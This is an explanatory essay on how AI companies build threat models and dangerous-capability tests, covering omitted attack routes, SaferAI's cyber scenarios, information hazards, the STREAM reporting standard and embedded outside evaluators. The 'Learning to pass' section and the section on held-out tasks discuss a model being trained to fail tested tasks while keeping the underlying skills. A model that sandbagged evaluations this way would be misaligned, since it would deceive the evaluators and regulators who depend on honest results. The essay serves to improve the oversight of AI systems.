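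The analyst can then delete each detail and see whether the test plan changes. Without the limit to weekends, participants would get about 90 days instead of 26. The garage affects what equipment they have. The grudge and the deadline make no difference to a laboratory task, so the analyst can drop them. The scenario then covers 25% of these attackers instead of 6%, with no change to the test.

A scenario can state other details as limits. If people with the model can't complete the task in three full months, people with the model who have only weekends presumably can't either, so one trial would cover both. This reasoning works for the success rate but not for uplift, because someone short of time may gain more from a model that saves time.

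An unlikely scenario can still lead to a useful test. For example, an attacker may be unlikely to assemble DNA in a rented garage, but many attackers working elsewhere would also need to assemble DNA, so a test of that step is relevant to them too. The scenario's probability matters mainly when a company uses it to decide which test to fund or to estimate risk from a test result.

### Routes left out

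Suppose that ten people a year attempt an attack, five by each of two routes, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A company tests whether its model helps with the first route, finds that it doesn't, and reports a clean result. The test was sound, but it provides no information about the second route. If the model raises the chance of success there to 6%, the expected number of successful attacks doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a year.

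Attackers who planned to take the first route may also switch to the second when they find that the model doesn't help with the first. If all five switch, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 0.6 a year. The model has then tripled the risk, even though the company's finding about the first route is still correct.

Switching also weakens safeguards that block only one route. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from a team led by the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, distinguishes attackers who can try several methods in one attack from those who can try only one. If two independent ways of breaking into a network each work 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 51% chance of getting in, and closing one of them cuts this to 30%. An attacker who can try only one still has a 30% chance after the closure, because they can switch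 to the method that remains open. A filter that stopped a model from helping with one method would have just as little effect on this second attacker.

There is little public evidence on how often attackers switch methods. SaferAI's team mentions the ransomware group Clop, which was known for both encrypting its victims' files and stealing their data, but increasingly just steals the data. A test built around encryption would cover a step that this group now often skips. The team cites Clop as an example of how quickly cybercrime changes, and doesn't link the group's change to any particular defence.

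Detail can exclude routes within a single step too. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also from SaferAI, an expert asked whether a state could get into a network can draw on everything they know about how states do it. Splitting the question into specific methods will inevitably leave some out. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate neighbouring steps, so the combined figure might describe no attack that anyone could carry out. Narrower questions are easier to answer, though, and can show which step contributes most to the risk. As a compromise, SaferAI stops dividing a step when choosing particular methods would introduce more error than letting experts consider all of them.

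Expert review is only a partial safeguard. To test its review process, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, before sending the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and he was checking steps already listed. Noticing that a whole route is missing is probably harder.

### Learning to pass

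In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. The software could detect the tests because the procedure was fixed and known in advance.

Clear public cases of this kind are hard to find in dangerous capability testing. Benchmarks for useful skills have a related problem, because a model may have trained on the questions. SaferAI's methodology paper gives this as one reason scores approach the maximum. But training on the questions in a test for dangerous capabilities would normally raise the score and make the model look more dangerous. A developer that wanted a reassuring result would have to lower the score, for example by training the model to refuse or fail the tested tasks while leaving closely related skills intact.

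An honest repair can look much the same from outside. After Amazon's radiological fix, for example, its model no longer exceeded the uplift criteria. The changes may have worked for radiological threats in general, or mainly for the kind of plan the study covered. Nothing suggests that Amazon was gaming its own test, and a company should retest after a repair. But a second result under the same criteria can't by itself show how broadly the repair works.

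### The claim that nothing is missing

Anthropic's earlier policy promised "a compelling case" that no threat model it had left untested carried a substantial amount of risk. If a company could show this, overly specific scenarios would matter much less, because the routes to harm they left out would carry little risk.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI took the promise as a sign of a sincere attempt to map every threat. But it gave Anthropic only 25% for its risk modelling method, partly because the policy didn't explain how the company would make its case in practice or identify the bottlenecks. It also gave Anthropic 0% for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for kinds of harm that nobody has listed, because the policy had no procedure for finding new threats before release.

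SaferAI was scoring written policies, so Anthropic may have had an unpublished method or made its case in reports on individual models. The criticism still seems fair, because without a stated method readers can't tell what would count as a compelling case, and a list of the threats a company has considered doesn't show that the list is complete. The word "substantial" also needs a number. Omitting one threat that carries 2% of the total risk might be acceptable, but ten such omissions would leave out 20%.

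Even a complete list of serious threats would go out of date as models gained new abilities. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that when it drafted its first policy, in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own, and the company says that new risks emerged with each new ability.

A company could at least estimate how many threat models it had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, the company could have two teams each list threat models and count how many appear on both lists. If each team lists 20 and 16 appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. The lists contain 24 different threat models, so about one is missing. If only eight appear on both, the estimated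 total is 50, and about 18 are missing.

Teams with similar training will tend to overlook the same threats, so this method would probably underestimate the gap. It also counts all threats equally, although one missing threat could account for most of the risk. A small gap therefore wouldn't prove the claim of completeness, though a large one would disprove it. The teams would have to work separately, because experts who are shown a finished risk model may shift their own estimates towards it, as SaferAI's cyber team warns.

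### Choosing scenarios from a grid

SaferAI chose its scenarios systematically. Its methodology paper starts with a grid of attackers, targets and types of attack. Combining RAND's five levels of attacker with 16 sectors of US infrastructure and seven types of attack would give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. For the cyber study, the team arrived at nine scenarios by grouping similar targets, working out a fuller list of attacks with experts, and applying four rules. It favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations, kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates.

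| Attacker's level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages and business email fraud |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion using purchased login details |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and malware that steals information |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
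| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware combined with data theft |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware combined with data theft |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC5 | Espionage targets | Data theft using malware that changes its form |

Readers can see from the grid what the team left out, which they can't do when a company just announces a scenario. The selection rules are easier to dispute. The team removed amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, but evaluators would especially want to know about a model that made such attacks realistic. SaferAI acknowledges a related difficulty with attacks that don't happen yet. If no amateurs attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and the risk can't be expressed as a multiple of it.

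In the models, AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. That proportion can't be generalized to all cyberattacks, because the team had followed its rule of choosing scenarios in which it expected AI to help.

A shared grid makes studies easier to compare, as long as they use the same categories and pick the same cells. Two groups that each chose nine scenarios by their own rules might have only two or three in common, and their totals would then measure different things. SaferAI also expects to replace scenarios as cybercrime changes, which keeps the set relevant but makes totals harder to compare from year to year.

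### Changing one element at a time

SaferAI's nine scenarios include two pairs that differ only in the size of the target, built to see whether AI would help attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. For ransomware, the estimates showed more attackers going after small companies as AI improved, but little change in the number going after large ones. A study of small companies alone would have found a worrying increase without showing that it might not extend to larger victims. For infrastructure, the estimates suggested that AI would draw more attackers to large facilities, but successful attacks would increase less there than at small ones.

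These findings are tentative. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, AI models stood in for them in the others, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. But the design is also useful for trials with people. Evaluators could compare a model's uplift for participants with $5,000 and with $50,000. If the uplift was similar, they could state the result for that whole range of budgets; otherwise, they would need to specify the budget.

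The number of trials grows quickly. With four elements and three possible values for each, testing every combination would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 trials. Starting from one base case and changing one element at a time would take only nine. This smaller design can miss effects that depend on two elements together, such as extra money helping only people who have time to spend it. Its results are easy to compare within the family, but two companies with different base cases could each run nine trials and have none in common.

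### Tests that don't depend on one story

Evaluators can address more of the risk with one test if they test a bottleneck that several routes share. Suppose a company identifies five equally risky routes, and four of them require the same skill. A test of that skill bears on 80% of the identified risk, while a simulation of one route bears on 20%. Other companies can run the same test even if they worry about different routes, so this remedy reduces comparability the least. It works best for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that has the skill may still fail to help with the rest of a particular attack.

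A step that appears in every scenario may not be the best one to test, because AI may help with it more in some scenarios than in others. SaferAI divided its attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods under 14 aims. Overall, its estimates suggested that AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage. But the pattern varied a great deal between scenarios, and in some of them AI appeared to make getting in slightly harder. That result may come from the way the AI estimators expressed uncertainty, but the variation is still a reason to check each scenario before relying on a shared test.

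Held-out tasks, which evaluators keep secret from developers, help detect whether a model has only learned to pass the test. Suppose a developer retrains a model after a bad result, and its score on the 50 known tasks falls from 70% to 20%. If it still scores 65% on 50 new tasks that require the same skills, the retraining mostly changed how it performs on the known tasks and left those skills largely intact. Some of the new tasks should also come from other routes, because new tasks based on the same scenario can't test for what the scenario left out.

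Outsiders can't inspect secret tasks, and replacing them regularly makes scores hard to compare over time. If last year's model scored 60% on last year's tasks and the new model scores 55% on this year's, the new model may be weaker or the tasks may be harder. The developer could find out by running the old model on the new tasks, provided it has kept that model available. If the old model scored only 40%, the new model would be stronger. SaferAI considers comparable results important enough to exclude benchmarks scored by another AI system, because a change to the scorer would invalidate earlier results.

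Open-ended red-teaming is the only one of these remedies aimed at finding threats nobody has listed. None of the 12 developers whose policies SaferAI assessed scored above 10% for committing to it. OpenAI's first framework strongly emphasized looking for "unknown unknowns", but the company later removed that emphasis.

This remedy's results are also the hardest to compare across models. Teams vary in skill, so a longer list of problems may reflect better testers rather than a more dangerous model, and finding no problems doesn't rule any out. Evaluators can make the results somewhat more comparable by turning each discovery into a fixed task and running it on older models too. SaferAI found no developer that had committed to adding its red-teamers' discoveries to its threat models.

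## How much of a threat model can be published

If red-teamers discover that a model helps with a step where most attackers would fail, other evaluators will want the details so they can repeat the test. An attacker would want them too. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

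Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard is specific material, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea whose details a capable person could work out alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective idea, even if it is already in print. Threat models mostly create attention hazards, because an attacker has many possible ways to do harm and may not know which would work. Suppose he is considering ten methods, only one of which he could carry out, and needs a month to investigate each. On average, he would find the right one after five and a half months. If a published threat model narrowed the list to two, he would need a month and a half.

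Readers can also learn which step stops most people from a published threat model, and that an AI model removes the obstacle from a published test result. Without them, the balloon club might have spent its money on a better design. With them, it would know to work on the software instead and which AI model could help write it.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. The pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to publish, and any piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing. The hazard also depends on who is likely to misuse the information. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, researchers can share facts that are easy to rediscover, because those groups probably know them already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never find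 even an easy fact on their own.

The actor in a threat model therefore affects how much of the rest a company can publish. A beginner might need a report to find out where beginners get stuck, but a state laboratory doesn't. Much of the testing described so far concerns beginners, so the bottlenecks it covers need more protection than those in a threat model about states.

### What each part gives away

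A plausible rule is to publish the actor, harm level, baseline, scoring range and decision rule, and to withhold the tasks and the ranking of bottlenecks. The table covers the same two questions for each part of a threat model and its test.

| Part | What an attacker could gain | What a reviewer could check | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Usually nothing | Whether the participants resemble the attacker | Publish |
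| Pathway | An order of work, if the steps are detailed | Whether the company left out a route | Publish broad stages |
| Bottleneck | Where to concentrate effort | Whether the test covers the step that matters | Publish the general kind of obstacle, withhold the exact step and the ranking |
| Harm level | Very little | Whether the scenarios are the right size | Publish |
| Baseline | A reading list, if it names the best sources | Whether the comparison was fair | Publish the kind of resources and the success rate |
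| Access conditions | Ways round the safeguards, if it describes them | How hard the testers tried | Publish the version, tools and budget, withhold the bypass methods |
| Task content | Instructions, if the task is close to the real one | Whether the task is relevant and the scoring correct | Publish harmless tasks, redact the others |
| Scoring range and decision rule | Usually nothing | Whether any result could have crossed the line | Publish |
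| Results | Which model helps, and with what | Whether the conclusion follows | Publish, if necessary after a repair |

The rule mostly holds, but each of the supposedly safe parts can reveal sensitive information. Critics of novice trials want evaluators to consider a trained person who lacks one skill. A profile of that person has to name the missing skill, which reveals the bottleneck. A decision rule with a separate limit for each bottleneck would list them all, although a company could publish the limits and label the steps A, B and C instead of naming them.

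Publishing a baseline can be hazardous when its materials are too helpful. On the longest virology task in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, everyone received one scientific paper, after which the internet group did about as well as the model group. If a document made that much difference to a dangerous task, naming it in a report would create an attention hazard, even though anyone could already download it.

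Even stating a general concern about a kind of harm can backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Geneva protocols' public rejection of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and began its own programme. Al-Qaeda did something similar in response to American worries about bioterrorism. These cases are good reasons to be careful about publishing a new concern, but weaker reasons to withhold a figure such as "thousands of deaths from one attack", because AI companies and governments have discussed biological weapons in public for years.

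Whether to publish scores is harder to decide. In its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best-performing models refused more than 90%. An attacker could conclude that Sol let such prompts through more than three times as often as those models did. He could also have learned this by trying several products, at some risk of losing his accounts. Publishing the score gives OpenAI a reason to improve its safeguards and lets customers and governments compare developers, which probably outweighs the few hours it saves an attacker. The balance would be different if a score identified one dangerous topic on which the model never refused, and the evaluator could then give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing. Amazon, for instance, reported its radiological result together with the fix.

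Some of the supposedly hazardous parts can be published too. Google DeepMind published a full ranking of the phases of a cyberattack that take the most effort. Experienced attackers presumably know what takes them longest, and defenders can use the ranking to decide what to protect. In biology, OpenAI and others have publicly named hands-on laboratory skill as a barrier for beginners. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. By that standard, naming such a broad barrier adds almost nothing, though naming the particular technique at which most beginners fail could add much more.

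Companies also keep tasks secret so that models can't train on the answers. That protects the test rather than the public, and it doesn't justify withholding the number of questions or how well experts did on them.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to settle what a company should publish. They revised it after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers question benchmarks about chemical and biological risks, but not red-teaming or uplift trials. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

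- **Threat relevance:** the actor, the kind of agent, the AI capability of concern, the scores that would count for or against it, and an example question with an answer.
- **Test construction:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and how far the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards in force, any attempts to get round them, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
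- **Performance:** typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited and motivated them, and what time and resources they had.
- **Interpretation:** the company's conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, what it expects from the model in the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed.

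A grader gives one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for partial success. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion that applies. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the tests were good, because a company can describe a poor test thoroughly.

STREAM separates public from sensitive material in much the same way as the table. The actor, the thresholds and the baseline belong in the public report. The report only needs to give a broad category for the agent, such as known or new, or viral or bacterial. McCaslin and colleagues treat any detailed information about acquiring weapons or completing critical parts of an attack as hazardous, along with little-known details about particular pathogens. A company can leave these out without losing points if it gives them to an independent party,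 such as a government AI safety institute, and says so in its report. The independent party must then provide a statement about what it saw.

The standard also asks companies to disclose a test's main limitations, which could reveal what attackers need. One of the example answers avoids this problem. The imaginary company says that about 30% of its questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse wouldn't involve, but doesn't name the techniques. A reader can then discount the score without learning which techniques would be more useful.

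Reed and colleagues, all of whom helped write STREAM, scored three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. No report met the other seven. (The total is below 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.) On their best-reported benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report five of 19.

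Secrecy doesn't explain all of these gaps. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison makes the model look considerably more capable, and publishing it would not have helped an attacker. None of the reports fully described how testers had elicited the model's best performance. Some of that detail could help attackers or competitors, but a company could still publish the rest.

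The scores depended on judgement, so two analysts scored most of the benchmarks separately, and all three authors settled disagreements. They also sent the results to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but their study covered too short a period to show a trend. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for 2026 system cards.

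### What secrecy hides

One argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back a publication. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to do more damage than overestimating it. A company that isn't sure whether a bottleneck is common knowledge should therefore hesitate to name it.

But Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

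AI companies face a similar trade-off, with the added problem that secrecy can protect their reputations. Anthropic published both its fivefold uplift threshold and the internet group's score, which allowed Ho and Berg to see that the threshold was probably impossible to reach. If Anthropic had withheld either number on security grounds, the threshold would have looked rigorous. Ho and Berg also found that developers often withhold harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

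Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A redacted report should state which reason applies to each gap. The public has a much stronger interest in keeping the bottleneck in building a weapon secret than in protecting a company's training methods.

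The timing of a redaction also matters. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on modified bird flu, but one of the researchers had already presented his work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute at this stage draws attention to the information and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. Bostrom similarly notes that censorship can convince an adversary that an idea is worth pursuing.

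An AI company could give away a result in the same way. If it published scores for four kinds of attack and blacked out the fifth, readers would guess that the fifth was worrying. To avoid this, the company could decide when it registers the trial which categories of information to withhold, and withhold them whatever the result.

### Letting outsiders see the rest

Proxy tasks reduce the need for secrecy. A company can describe a harmless cell-growing exercise in full, and another laboratory can repeat it. But the explanation of why the exercise corresponds to a step in an attack, which is the part readers most need to check, may be sensitive.

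Redaction can preserve some of the evidence. In STREAM's sample question, black bars cover the pathogen and the details of the answer, but the approximate length of each missing passage is still visible. The sample also lists the question's difficulty as 54th percentile. A reviewer can tell that the test requires a long written procedure rather than a choice from a list, and that the example isn't unusually hard. Only somebody with access to the full text can check whether the answer is correct and whether the procedure matters to an attacker.

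Government institutes are obvious candidates to review threat models. Several developers already share evaluation details with them, according to Reed and colleagues, and AISI has tested models before release with their classifiers off. But an institute can test a model without reviewing the company's threat model. It could find that the model is good at virology without seeing why the company chose virology troubleshooting as its bottleneck.

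The value of a confidential review also depends on what the reviewer may publish. Readers learn almost nothing from "We have reviewed the company's methods." A more useful statement would be: "We saw all 33 questions. Most concern the step that the company considers hardest, but six have disputed answers, and the company's evidence that this step is the hardest comes from two experts." This reveals no technique, but it would let readers judge how much weight the test deserves. The US Government Accountability Office did something similar when it publicly criticised how regulators had set the design basis threat but withheld the restricted details.

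### The evaluators inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. Some dangers arise while a company is using the model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research had an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument still applies to threat models, which outsiders can't assess by testing the finished product.

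Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears design leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The six can't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

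Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and it can redact only narrow categories of information that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. This is an improvement on a review that readers have to take on trust, because Anthropic now risks public criticism if it makes an unjustified redaction. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

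The evaluators' independence still has limits. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that AI companies choose their own evaluators. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access.

OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

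For biological threat models, the most important restriction may be that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR doesn't need such approval. SecureBio has the expertise to notice a badly chosen bottleneck. Tighter control over biological details is reasonable, since they are among the most dangerous an evaluator could leak, but that control doesn't require a veto over the reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review. It could start by letting SecureBio publish its verdict on whether the tests cover the right steps, with the names of those steps removed.
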